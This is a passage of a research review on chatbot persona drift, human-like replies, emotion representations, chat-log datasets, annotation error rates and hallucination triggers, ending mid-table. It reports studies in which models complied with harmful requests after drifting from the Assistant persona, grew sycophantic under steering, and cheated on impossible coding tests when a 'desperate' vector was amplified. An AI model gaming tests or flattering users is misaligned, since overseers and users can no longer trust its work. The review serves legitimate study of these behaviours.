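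Lu and colleagues measured the connection with harm more generally using two-turn conversations. The first turn gave the model a role and an unrelated question, and the second contained a harmful request. The further the first reply was from the Assistant end, the more often the model complied, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Distance explains only about 15 to 27 percent of the variation in harmful replies. A demon gives more harmful replies than an angel, though both are about equally far from the Assistant. The test also used an explicit role to move the model, so it is weaker evidence about gradual drift in an ordinary conversation.

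*Activation capping* limits the movement. If **a** has length 1 and τ is the lowest position allowed, the program changes the hidden state only when it falls below τ:

**h**_new = **h** + (τ − **h** · **a**)**a**, if **h** · **a** < τ

With a threshold of 10, the cap moves a hidden state at position 7 up by 3 and leaves one at position 12 unchanged, whereas ordinary steering would push both. The cap worked best in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, with the threshold τ near the Assistant's typical position.

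The paper reports that capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60 percent on prompts that asked for a harmful persona (Anthropic's summary says roughly 50 percent). Performance did not fall overall on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the settings partly by their results on these same tests, so the figures are probably too favorable. None of the tests measured fiction or role-play, where a user may want the model to leave the Assistant persona, so capping could have a drawback that the tests did not detect.

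Lu and colleagues also replayed the troubling conversations with capping switched on and the user's messages unchanged. Qwen's replies now hedged about whether it was conscious, and Llama's identified the user's distress and suggested contact with other people. Capping was the only change made, so the replays are fairly direct evidence that movement along the axis contributed to the harmful replies. But they cover only a handful of conversations, and a real user would have reacted to the new replies.

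### How human-like behaviour appears over several turns

AnthroBench, the benchmark that Ibrahim and colleagues built around their list of 14 human-like behaviours, scores the text a reader would see, which a position on an axis doesn't show.

The researchers wrote 120 opening questions to elicit these behaviours, such as "What was your favourite thing to do as a child?" They adapted each one to eight situations, including planning a trip, looking for a new career and coping with burnout. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the user for five turns, with instructions to write briefly and casually, stay on the opening question and avoid flattering the chatbot. This produced 960 conversations with each of four chatbots: Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large. Three judge models labelled every reply, and a behaviour counted as present if two of them agreed. For the use of "I", the researchers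 counted pronouns.

Conversations about friendship and life coaching contained the most human-like behaviour. For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came in turns 2 to 5, so a single-question test would have missed those.

That is a good reason to test whole conversations, but it doesn't show that chatbots become more human-like as they talk. If a behaviour has a constant 10 percent chance of appearing in each reply, about 76 percent of the five-turn conversations that contain it will show it for the first time after turn 1. That share is above 50 percent for any constant chance below roughly 48 percent.

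Ibrahim and colleagues also asked whether one human-like reply makes another more likely. For behaviour categories *A* and *B*, they calculated

P(*B* in the next reply | *A* in this reply) − P(*B* in the next reply)

where the second term is an average over all preceding replies. Human-like behaviour was more likely after a human-like reply than after one with no such behaviour. The effect was strongest for the rarer claims about feelings and bodies.

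A chatbot's human-like replies could well make its later replies more human-like, because they become part of its input for the next turn. But human-like replies could also cluster because some conversations produce more of them than others. Suppose half the conversations are about friendship, with human-like claims in 40 percent of replies, and half are about planning, with such claims in 5 percent. The overall rate is 22.5 percent, but it rises to about 36 percent among replies that follow one with a human-like claim, even if no reply influences another, because most such claims come from the friendship conversations. To test whether one reply influences the next, researchers could replace a human-like reply with a neutral one and see whether the next reply changes.

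### The same message after different conversations

*Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tested whether earlier turns affect a chatbot's reply when the latest message stays the same. Simulated users revealed personal information at four levels, from public facts to emotional vulnerability. One conversation might become gradually more intimate, while another was intimate throughout. The researchers then added the same test messages to both and compared the replies of Qwen3-32B, Phi-4, Gemma 3 27B and GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 measures, including those from AnthroBench.

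The conversation history made a detectable difference in 119 of 832 comparisons, or 14 percent. It most often affected whether the model accepted the user's view of a situation. It also affected how often the model claimed to share the user's feelings or experiences, in 11 of 32 comparisons. Most comparisons showed no detectable effect, which fits reasonably well with the importance of the latest message in Lu and colleagues' experiment.

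The most intimate moment and the order of the disclosures made little difference. Changing both the depth of disclosure and the number of deep turns affected 20 percent of comparisons, and Kwok and colleagues attribute this to accumulated exposure. But changing the average depth alone affected fewer than 1 percent, and they acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of depth, duration and recency. Of the 38 differences present at the end of an intimate stretch, 30 were still detectable after four turns of small talk, though the median effect had fallen to 58 percent of its original size.

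Some of this carry-over is reasonable. A user told GPT-5.6 Sol about their panic attacks, and several practical messages later the model suggested what to do if searching for a document set off another. A good friend might do the same, but the researchers don't know whether users would find the suggestion attentive or unnecessary.

Long stretches of technical work can also affect later replies. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) took coding sessions donated by programmers, copied the conversations at various points, and asked the model an unrelated question in each copy. When asked for its favourite programming language, one model chose Python after the real session but said it had no preferences after meaningless filler text of the same length. On a scale from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully Assistant-like), 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after one representative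 session than after the filler.

This may not contradict Lu and colleagues' finding that coding keeps models in the Assistant persona, because they recorded activations while the model was helping with code, whereas here the model was asked personal questions afterwards. Scrambled sessions and unrelated ones had effects similar to the real history, so the cause probably isn't anything specific that the programmer said. The filler is also an odd comparison, because a model may be more guarded after pages of nonsense. The effects were largest on five questions about coding, and nearly all the models showed smaller effects on the full set of 25.

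A chatbot sometimes becomes more human-like by returning to its default style. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) tested three models with instructions to be cold. Over several turns, all three became warmer and more human-like, and their style moved closer to how they write without such instructions. If a model is friendly by default, the Assistant persona itself can make its replies sound human.

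### Representations of emotion

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied what Claude Sonnet 4.5 computes when it writes in warm or distressed language. They had the model write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over the stories about that emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions.

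The resulting vectors respond to the meaning of a situation, not only to emotional words. When a user reported feeling great after taking Tylenol, the "terrified" vector became more active as the stated dose rose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams. The emotion in a user's message can differ from the emotion in the reply. Activity at the marker that opens the Assistant's turn predicted the reply's emotional tone better than activity at the end of the user's message did (correlations of 0.87 and 0.59).

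Steering, which strengthens or weakens a vector, shows that the vectors influence behaviour. One user believed that their paintings predicted disasters. Claude normally suggested coincidence and proposed a test with sealed, dated paintings. When researchers strengthened the "loving" vector, Claude called the paintings "a profound gift". Weakening the vector made Claude blunter. Strengthening "happy" or "calm" also increased sycophancy. Training for warmth likewise makes models agree with more false beliefs, and the steering results suggest that warmth and agreement are also connected inside the model.

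Emotional words in a log don't reliably reveal these representations. In another experiment, Claude had to write code that would pass impossible tests. Its rate of cheating rose from about 5 percent with the "desperate" vector strongly suppressed to about 70 percent with it strongly amplified. In a published example with the vector amplified, the text showed no clear sign of desperation.

Sofroniew and colleagues found no evidence that the model has a lasting mood. Its emotion vectors follow whichever emotion matters for the words it is processing, and they work the same way for the user, the Assistant and characters in a story. The model can still keep track of someone's feelings by using earlier text, so a conversation could seem to have a lasting mood just because emotional messages remain in the context window.

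The researchers stress that none of this shows that the model feels anything. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) adds that steering would work even if the vectors only represented human emotions that the model had learned to write about, since the model uses these concepts to predict text. It argues that evidence for an emotion of the model's own would have to track the system's own history and circumstances. One of Anthropic's examples comes close to this, as the "desperate" vector became active when Claude noticed during a coding session that it had used 501,000 tokens. But a story about someone running out of time would probably activate the vector too, so the example doesn't settle whether the emotion is the model's own.

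### Prompts that induce a mood

Psychologists use standard texts and exercises to make people temporarily sad or anxious, and several researchers have tried them on chatbots. *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (2025) found that traumatic stories raised GPT-4's reported anxiety, and that mindfulness exercises lowered it, though not to its starting level.

In June 2026, Magdalena Wekenborg and colleagues published a broader study, *Large language models as models of human psychopathology*, in *The Lancet Digital Health*. According to TU Dresden's *Advancing research on the human mind* (2026), they used text prompts to induce anxiety, fear, anger, disgust, sadness, worry and stress in six models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama. The models then rated their own states. Wekenborg told Nautilus in *Does Your Chatbot Need a Therapist?* (2026) that the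 effects were specific, so a sadness prompt raised sadness but not anger or disgust. Larger models generally responded more strongly.

The researchers ran each condition five times and included a neutral exercise, which lowered the ratings much less than mindfulness did. The extra text alone therefore probably doesn't explain the recovery. But the recovery was incomplete, according to Héctor Aceituno Cea, an outside expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A study shows that some AI models can simulate emotions* (2026). Sadness, anger and disgust stayed above their starting levels.

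The ratings show little more than that the prompts changed the models' answers. If a prompt describes sadness and the next question asks how sad the model is, a high number is the obvious continuation. Wekenborg concedes that the models may have recognised the study's design and given the expected answers. More interestingly, a model completed unrelated sentences more negatively after a sadness prompt. But a model playing a sad character would do this too, and Aceituno Cea notes that the researchers tested the effect in only one model.

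For a user, it may not matter much whether the model has a state or plays a part, since the wording of the reply changes either way. Wekenborg gives the example of a stressed doctor whose messages might make a clinical chatbot's answers worse. The study didn't test this, but researchers could by asking a model the same medical question in calm and stressed wording.

### Simulated users and small models

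Simulated users let researchers repeat a conversation hundreds of times without exposing anyone to harm, but how these users behave depends on their instructions. AnthroBench's user model had to stay on an opening question that often asked about the chatbot's life or feelings, so its results don't estimate how often such replies occur in everyday use. Replacing the user model with GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro, or making the simulated user needy or sceptical, changed how often individual behaviours occurred but not the order of the four broad groups.

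Human raters gave AnthroBench's simulated user an average score of 4.46 out of 5 for seeming human, compared with 3.47 for the chatbots. These scores show that the simulated user's messages were convincing, but not whether real people would send them in the same order. A real user might change the subject or leave when a chatbot claims to have had a childhood.

Two language models can also reinforce each other's behavior. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which Llama 2 70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. In Lu and colleagues' conversations, the simulated user's next message depended on the tested model's last reply, so the simulated user may have caused some of the escalation. Using three different user models and having people read the transcripts reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

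The results also depend on which models were tested. Lu and colleagues needed access to activations, so they used models well behind the best even when the paper appeared, and none of them reasoned before replying. AnthroBench's four chatbots date from 2024. Ding and colleagues covered many newer models, and the average effect among those they tested most fully ranged from a drop of 0.83 points to a rise of 0.15. Neither the developer nor the amount of reasoning predicted the effect well, so its size in one model is a poor guide to its size in another.

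## How researchers collect and label chat logs

Simulated users can show how a model reacts to a certain kind of message, but not how often real people send one. For that, researchers need logs of real conversations, which they get from public collections, from users who share their own histories, or from inside the companies that run the chatbots. Each source leaves out some people and conversations, and labelling adds errors. A pattern in labelled logs may therefore come from how researchers collected or labelled them rather than from the chatbot.

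### Public collections

The website behind LMSYS-Chat-1M let people try chatbots for free. According to *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026), visitors could talk to a single model, compare two anonymous models picked at random, or compare two they chose. The collection includes chats with 25 models from up to 210,000 IP addresses but little information about the users, according to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026). Many users presumably came to test chatbots rather than to complete a task, so trick questions are probably more common there than in everyday use. A newer collection, Arena Human Preference 140K, probably has the same bias. It contains comparisons from April to July 2025 and users' judgments of which reply was better.

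WildChat offered free access to OpenAI's models to people who agreed to share their conversations. The first large release has about 1.04 million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, mainly with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. A later release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini account for 90 percent of its conversations, according to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026). The service used the models through OpenAI's API, presumably without ChatGPT's system prompt or stored memory, so its replies may differ from those ChatGPT users saw.

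The later release is much less varied than its size suggests. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* removed duplicates, conversations from the earlier release and everything not in English, which left about 1.02 million conversations. A filter for repeated wording then removed three-quarters of those. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) traced large spikes late in the period to what looks like automated use, with many prompts built on identical templates for tasks such as translation. One cleaning step in that study excluded 3,099 internet addresses, fewer than 0.2 percent of the total, which removed 677,000 conversations, about a fifth of the collection. Rates calculated from the raw file therefore partly reflect the requests of a few scripts.

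WildChat also has few regular users. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that about 95 percent appear only once, and only 837 had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. The dataset is therefore poorly suited to studying how someone's relationship with a chatbot develops over months. Users also knew in advance that others would read their messages, and some may have held back anything intimate. If they did, human-like replies could look rarer than they are, because such replies are most likely in emotional conversations.

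Filtering adds to the problem. The public version of WildChat-4.8M leaves out 1.54 million conversations that a filter classed as toxic, about a third of the original. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) started from the earlier release and excluded conversations tagged as explicit or adversarial before sampling 100,000 for labelling. That makes sense for a study of ordinary failures, but sexual role-play probably contains many chatbot claims to have a body, and a count based on either dataset would miss many of them.

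Other collections consist of conversations that users chose to publish. ShareGPT gathered them through a browser extension. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains 142,808 conversations with ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude, collected from public links and dating from April 2023 to October 2025. It keeps the citations and visible reasoning that other collections drop, so anyone checking for hallucinations can see what source the chatbot gave.

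Conversations that users choose to share are useful for finding examples of a behavior but not for estimating how common it is, because people are more likely to share conversations they find striking. Suppose a chatbot claims to have a human past in 2 percent of conversations, and users share 10 percent of those but only 1 percent of the rest. The claim will then appear in about 17 percent of the shared conversations.

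### Donated histories and company logs

The GDPR, the European data protection law, gives people the right to a copy of the data a company holds on them. *Bowling with ChatGPT* used this right to build the InVivoGPT collection from the ChatGPT histories of people with at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days. Their conversations averaged six turns, nearly twice as many as those of comparable WildChat users. People who donate old histories weren't writing for researchers when they typed them, so knowing they were observed can't have changed what they wrote.

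People who donate their chat logs can delete conversations first, and those with the most embarrassing histories may not donate at all. Donated collections also tend to be small, because researchers have to recruit donors one by one. But researchers can look for people with experiences that a random sample would rarely include, such as a long emotional attachment to a chatbot.

Companies have the most complete logs, often including the system prompt and exact model version that public collections lack, but outsiders can seldom use them. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* analysed conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot that cannot be released, and repeated the analysis on WildChat so that others could check at least part of it. OpenAI's 2025 study of how people use ChatGPT used automated classifiers to label messages so that no researcher had to read them, and tested the classifiers against human labels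 on WildChat conversations. This is a sensible compromise, but a classifier that works on WildChat may do worse on conversations that WildChat users would not have agreed to share.

| Source | How researchers get it | Models | Who or what is missing | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M, Arena 140K | Free website for trying and comparing chatbots | Many developers; 2023 and 2025 | People who just want a task done | Anyone who accepts the terms |
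| WildChat | Free access in return for data | OpenAI only; 2023 to 2025 | Regular users, private matters | Anyone, though the public version omits toxic conversations |
| ShareChat | Links that users made public | Five services; 2023 to 2025 | Conversations nobody thought worth sharing | Anyone |
| InVivoGPT | Histories requested under the GDPR | ChatGPT | Occasional users, people unwilling to donate | Depends on what donors agreed to |
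| Company logs | The service stores them | One company's products | Users of rival products | Employees and selected partners |

### Consent, personal data and access

Consent is clearest for WildChat, whose users opted in, and for donated histories, but weaker for shared links. Someone who sends a friend a link to a conversation has technically made it public, but may never have expected researchers to collect it. In the summer of 2025, reporters found thousands of shared ChatGPT conversations in Google's search results, some of them very personal. Users had ticked a box that allowed this, but many seem not to have understood the setting, and OpenAI withdrew it.

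Users paste in emails from colleagues and describe their partners' illnesses, but no form of user consent covers those people.

Collectors usually try to remove personal data before release. WildChat replaces each internet address with a *hash*, a scrambled code that stays the same for that address, so researchers can link conversations without seeing the address. These links are unreliable because one person may use several addresses and a whole office may share one. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* therefore treats its results about individual WildChat users with caution.

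Software can blank out most names and phone numbers in the text, but the details of someone's life are much harder to disguise. A message that mentions a rare illness, a small town and a recent divorce may identify its writer without containing a name. Removing more detail protects people better but leaves fewer statements that anyone can check.

The main dispute over access is about company logs. Outside researchers argue that they cannot verify what companies report about their own products. Companies answer that users did not write their messages for outsiders, and that a copy can't be recalled once released. Both points are right, and companies also have a commercial reason to prefer secrecy. The conflict reached the courts in a copyright suit against OpenAI by The New York Times and other publishers. In November 2025 a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over 20 million ChatGPT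 conversations with identifying details removed. A district judge upheld the order in January 2026, despite OpenAI's objection that almost none of the conversations had anything to do with the case.

Letting outsiders submit questions and receive only totals would avoid releasing any text. But they could not read the messages behind a surprising number, and reading those messages is often how researchers discover that a label is wrong.

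### Working from a fixed list of codes

Researchers can decide what to look for before labelling the logs. They write a *codebook*, a list of behaviours with definitions and examples, and raters mark which ones each message contains. AnthroBench uses a codebook of 14 human-like behaviours, with three language models as the raters. A language model used this way is called an *LLM annotator*.

With a fixed list of labels, researchers can compare counts between products or months. They must also settle awkward cases, such as whether a chatbot claims to have a body if it mentions its wooden leg after a user asks it to play a pirate. Researchers can add a rule for this to the codebook, but raters need to see the earlier request to apply it, so labelling messages one at a time without context will produce errors.

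The reported rate of a behaviour also depends on whether researchers count replies or conversations. If 3 percent of a chatbot's replies contain the behaviour and each reply is independent, 26 percent of ten-reply conversations will contain it at least once.

### Clio and the search for unforeseen patterns

A codebook cannot find a behaviour that nobody thought to list. The alternative is to let groups emerge from the data. The best-known system for this is Clio, which Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2024 and ran on a million conversations with Claude. It works in several steps:

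1. **Extraction.** A language model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted done. The researchers choose the question. The instructions tell the model to leave out names and other private details.
2. **Clustering.** A second program turns each answer into a list of numbers, placing answers with similar meanings close together. An algorithm called k-means then divides them into *k* groups. It assigns each answer to the nearest group centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until little changes.
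3. **Description.** A language model reads a sample of answers from a group, along with some from outside it for contrast, and writes a title and summary.
4. **Hierarchy.** The system sorts the groups into broader ones, so that "fix errors in Python code" might end up under "software development".
5. **Exploration.** Analysts browse the resulting map and see the titles, summaries and sizes of the groups, not the conversations.

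Clio applies its privacy thresholds between clustering and exploration. It discards a group unless it contains a minimum number of conversations from a minimum number of different accounts. The account minimum removes groups that contain many conversations from only a few accounts. If that minimum were ten, for example, Clio would discard a group of 300 conversations about one family's court case that all came from four accounts. A language model also checks the finished summaries for identifying details and removes groups that fail.

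Researchers tested Clio on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations whose subjects they knew, and it recovered the mix of subjects with 94 percent accuracy. This shows that Clio's steps work together, though artificial conversations are probably tidier than real ones.

Clio is much better at finding what people talk about than at finding odd sentences. If a chatbot writes "as a parent myself" once in a long conversation about a spreadsheet, a summary of the user's task will omit it. Researchers could ask at the extraction step whether the chatbot claimed any human experience, but then they already know what they are looking for, as with a codebook. The thresholds also hide strange behaviour that affects only a few users.

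The two approaches work best one after the other. Researchers can find a pattern by clustering, define it, and then count how often it appears in conversations that were not in the clustered set. Counting it in the same conversations would make chance groupings look like real patterns.

### Whether raters agree

A label means little if two careful people would choose different ones. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's *kappa*:

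κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of messages on which two raters agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

Kappa matters most for rare behaviours, because raters can agree on most messages even when they seldom flag the same ones. Suppose two raters read 100 messages and each flags five, but only two of the flags coincide. They agree on 94 messages, 92 of which neither rater flagged. Chance alone would produce agreement on 90.5, so kappa is only 0.37.

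In *FECT*, Shin, Matharu and colleagues (2025) at the customer-service software company Cresta had people judge whether one-sentence claims about call-centre conversations were factual. Without instructions, two raters agreed with a kappa of only 0.28. Kappa rose to 0.58 with a guideline that told raters to break each claim into parts and look for evidence for every part. The remaining disagreements were mostly about feelings and causes. In one conversation, a customer was "concerned" about a missing insurance card, and raters disagreed about whether that supported a claim that the customer was frustrated.

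Agreement between raters (kappa) reached 0.82 only after the researchers dropped the ambiguous claims. This is reasonable for a benchmark, which needs right answers, but someone labelling a real log can't drop every message that is hard to judge. Raters will also disagree about many human-like replies. For example, "I'm so glad you told me" could be a claim to have feelings or just good manners. Reporting how the raters split on such messages is more honest than forcing a single label.

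### How errors distort a rare behaviour

Raters can agree and still be wrong, and an LLM annotator can repeat the same mistake, so researchers compare its labels with labels that people have carefully checked. *Precision* is the share of flagged messages that contain the behaviour. *Recall* is the share of messages with the behaviour that the annotator flags. The *F1* score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall). The best LLM annotator that Shin and colleagues tested had an average F1 of 0.86 on the set without ambiguous claims.

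Consider an annotator that flags 6 percent of messages. Tests have shown that it finds 80 percent of true cases and wrongly flags 4 percent of the other messages. If π is the true rate, *s* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of flagged messages is

*q* = *s*π + *f*(1 − π)

and solving for the true rate gives

π = (*q* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*) = (0.06 − 0.04)/(0.80 − 0.04) ≈ 0.026

The true rate is about 2.6 percent, less than half of what the flags suggest. In 10,000 messages:

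| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour present | 211 | 52 | 263 |
| Behaviour absent | 389 | 9,348 | 9,737 |
| Total | 600 | 9,400 | 10,000 |

About two flags in three are false. The annotator rarely mislabels a message, but messages without the behaviour outnumber those with it 37 to 1, so even a small error rate produces many false flags. On a test set in which half the messages contained the behaviour, the same annotator would have a precision of 95 percent. Precision on a balanced benchmark is therefore a poor guide to precision on a log.

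The correction is only as accurate as the error rates used in it. If an annotator flags 20 of 500 clean messages, the estimated false-positive rate is 4 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2.3 to 5.7 percent. Putting the ends of that interval into the formula gives a range of 0.4 to 4.8 percent for the true rate. The formula can also give a negative number, which usually means that the assumed error rates don't fit this log.

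Checking only the flagged messages takes less work and measures precision directly. Moore and colleagues checked 133 flagged messages this way and confirmed 82 (62 percent). But this method can't show how many cases the annotator missed. To estimate recall, people also have to read messages the annotator didn't flag. At a true rate of 2.6 percent, they would have to read about 3,800 random messages to find 100 cases. Researchers can reduce the work by reading more of the messages the annotator found borderline, as long as they correct for having picked those messages more often.

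Errors also distort comparisons, which matter more than totals for finding triggers. Suppose human-like claims never occur in coding conversations and occur in 5 percent of replies in emotional ones. The annotator will flag 4 percent of coding replies and 7.8 percent of emotional ones, so the claims will look about twice as common in emotional conversations when they actually occur only there. The distortion is worse if the annotator's error rate depends on the subject. If it wrongly flags 2 percent of coding replies and 6 percent of emotional ones, emotional conversations will seem to triple the rate even if the behaviour never occurs. Researchers should measure the error rates separately for each group they compare.

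### Why hallucinations are harder to label

A rater can usually label a human-like reply by reading the conversation, but has to look up most factual claims, and a long answer can contain dozens. Some are about a document that the user uploaded but the log doesn't include. Others were true when the chatbot wrote them but have since become false, so a rater checking a 2023 reply in 2026 needs to know what was true in 2023.

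An LLM annotator with web search can do much of this, but not reliably. The labelling procedure that Obeso and colleagues used had a recall of 81 percent and a false-positive rate of 16 percent. If 5 percent of the names and dates in a log were invented, it would flag about 19 percent of them all, and roughly four in five of those flags would be false.

In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether 14 models could tell if a text contained an error, and then find and correct it. The researchers used language models to plant obvious and subtle errors in Wikipedia passages and in answers to factual questions. About half of the texts had no errors. An answer of "uncertain" earned half a point, so guessing and always answering "uncertain" would both score about 50 percent.

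Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 85 percent in English and 84 percent in Chinese. GPT-5.4 scored 71 percent in English, and most of the others scored between 50 and 70. Nearly all the models had more trouble pinpointing the error. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model that a researcher might run on private logs to avoid sending them to a company, scored 55 percent, barely better than guessing.

Another part of the test used only descriptions of people and things that don't exist, so a model that called everything false would have scored 100 percent. Several small models scored very high, including Qwen3-8B with 96 percent on the English texts. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 53 percent because it mostly answered "uncertain". But Qwen3-8B scored only 54 percent on the Wikipedia passages and factual answers, which suggests that it tended to call texts false whether or not they were. Most names in a chat log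 are real, so an annotator with this habit would be useless there.

The models did even worse on records of agents, which are programs that plan and use tools over many steps. The best score was 72 percent in English and 65 percent in Chinese, and several models scored at or very close to 50 percent in Chinese. These errors conflict with something earlier in the record, so finding them requires careful reading of a long text but no outside facts. Checking a reply against the conversation can therefore be hard too.

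Web search and step-by-step reasoning both improved the Qwen models' results, and search generally helped more. Training on 5,000 pairs of texts with and without planted errors raised scores on the same kind of test but lowered them on other tests of English text and agents. The trained models had apparently learned what planted errors look like, and natural errors may look different. However, Qiu and colleagues found that models that did well on planted errors also tended to do well on natural ones. Newer models will probably score higher, but researchers still need to measure an annotator's error rates on a sample of the log they want to label.

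### Errors that users do not notice

Users miss most errors, so labels based only on their reactions would be incomplete. A complaint, correction or thumbs-down could still mark a likely hallucination without anyone having to look anything up.

Futurism's *Alarming Study Finds That Most People Just Do What ChatGPT Tells Them* reports experiments by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave at the University of Pennsylvania, in which people could consult ChatGPT while answering reasoning and knowledge questions. In one experiment with 359 participants, those who consulted it followed its advice 92.7 percent of the time when it was right and 79.8 percent when it was wrong. People with a personal stake in the answer, or some expertise, may well be more careful than participants in an experiment.

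Still, users' reactions could be a poor basis for labeling answers as wrong. Suppose 10 percent of a chatbot's answers are wrong and users reject answers at the rates in the experiment. They would reject about 20 percent of the wrong answers, but also 7 percent of the right ones. Since right answers are nine times as common, fewer than a quarter of the rejected answers would be wrong. The log would be even less informative because many people who distrust an answer just close the window.

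The chatbot's style also affects what users notice. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar had 477 people try what they believed was a new health assistant, which gave them false information in a more or less conversational style. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that participants found the more conversational version more credible, even when it made absurd claims, such as ginger being a more effective cancer treatment than chemotherapy. When the researchers offered a way to check the information, nearly half used it. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button to check, and a warning icon alone did not reduce it.

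If a friendly tone makes users less likely to object, friendly replies will attract fewer complaints for the same number of errors. An analyst who used complaints to label hallucinations could then conclude that warmer chatbots hallucinate less, even though Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found in an experiment that training models for warmth makes them less accurate.

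## Which questions and conversations lead to hallucinations

Researchers can use chat logs to find which conversations contain many false answers, and experiments to test whether a particular feature of the input causes them. They have some evidence on six possible triggers: obscure subjects, false premises, missing information, requests for exact details, pressure from the user and long conversations. The experiments are mostly newer than the logs, but few use questions that real users typed.

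### Error rates in real conversations

The main public evidence from logs is AuthenHallu, a set of 800 question-and-answer pairs that Ren and colleagues labelled by hand. The pairs come from LMSYS-Chat-1M, so the models date from 2023 or earlier. Ren and colleagues kept only English conversations with exactly two questions and two answers, and dropped unsafe conversations, very short or long questions, and requests for stories or code. They grouped the remaining 25,600 or so by subject and picked 400 typical conversations, taking more from the larger groups. Three annotators labelled the first 200 conversations with moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.59), and one of them labelled the rest alone.

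The annotators found a hallucination in 31.4 percent of the replies, and 163 of the 400 conversations contained at least one. The rate was 60 percent for mathematics and number problems, 60 percent for dates, times and calendars, and 42 percent for questions about AI models and machine learning.

The figures for single subjects are very uncertain because the 400 conversations were split into 24 groups, an average of about 17 each. If 12 of 20 replies in a group are wrong, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 39 to 78 percent, and the highest of 24 small groups probably ranks first partly by chance. Mathematics is still a plausible worst subject, because the models of 2023 were poor at arithmetic. But none of these rates describes current chatbots, which are much better at mathematics and can often run code to check a sum or a date.

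Two earlier benchmarks also drew on real conversations. HaluEval-Wild collected difficult questions from users, and WildHallucinations asked models about people, places and things users had mentioned. Both are now mainly of historical interest because the models they tested are obsolete.

The most relevant newer figures come from OpenAI, which tested GPT-5.2 on thousands of prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations, Aigazine reports. In the reasoning version of the model, about 0.8 percent of claims were wrong, and 5.8 percent of replies contained at least one major error. This doesn't mean that replies became five times as accurate after 2023, because Ren and colleagues counted every kind of hallucination, including failures to do what the user asked. OpenAI's 5.8 percent covers only major errors, and a language model with web access did the checking.

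OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) compares newer models on three sets of prompts: ones resembling fact-heavy ChatGPT conversations, conversations in which users had flagged a factual error, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. GPT-5.6 Sol's factual error rate was roughly 60 percent lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on flagged conversations and was less likely to repeat the error a user had flagged.

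Testing on flagged conversations somewhat favours new models. Each conversation was included because an older model got something wrong, and since replies are partly random, even the older model would probably do better on a second try. GPT-5.6 Sol improved about as much on the other two sets, so this advantage probably isn't the main reason for its gain. OpenAI warns that it chose hard cases, so the rates don't show how often ChatGPT is wrong in everyday use. Two Stanford researchers told Fortune (2026) that the Astra card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

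### Obscure subjects and false premises

Models get few chances to learn rare facts in pretraining, so obscure subjects are a likely trigger for hallucinations. *WildHallucinations* found higher hallucination rates for things without a Wikipedia page. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test with short questions. They used the same question templates for real but little-known items (artworks in local galleries and research papers with fewer than 50 citations) and for invented artworks and papers. The models hallucinated more about the real items and were more likely to decline to answer when the item didn't exist.

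Fan and colleagues suggest that little-known items leave enough trace in the training data to prompt a guess, while invented ones leave none. This fits the evidence that models have an internal signal for names they recognise. GPT-5.2 declined to answer more often when it reasoned first, especially on little-known items, but DeepSeek's models declined less often.

A question about an invented title has a false premise because it assumes that the title exists. This evidence suggests that recent models often detect such premises. A false premise about someone famous, such as a nonexistent book by a well-known author, may be more likely to cause a hallucination, because a familiar name can switch off a model's default of declining to answer. The test didn't cover that case because its items were wholly fictitious.

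Specialist subjects overlap with obscure ones but aren't the same. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 142 factual questions. When the models attempted an answer, they got 57 percent of the specialist questions wrong and 34 percent of the general ones, and the gap was between 21 and 25 percentage points in every model. But 34 of the 64 specialist questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Those questions are hard because many people believe the wrong answer, rather than because the facts are obscure.

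### Missing information

The main experiment by Sadi and colleagues tested what happens when a question leaves out information needed to answer it. Each of the 142 questions had a full version and a version without the person or thing it was about. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Because each question appears in both forms, differences in difficulty between questions can't explain the result.

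| Outcome | Full question | Incomplete question |
|---|---|---|
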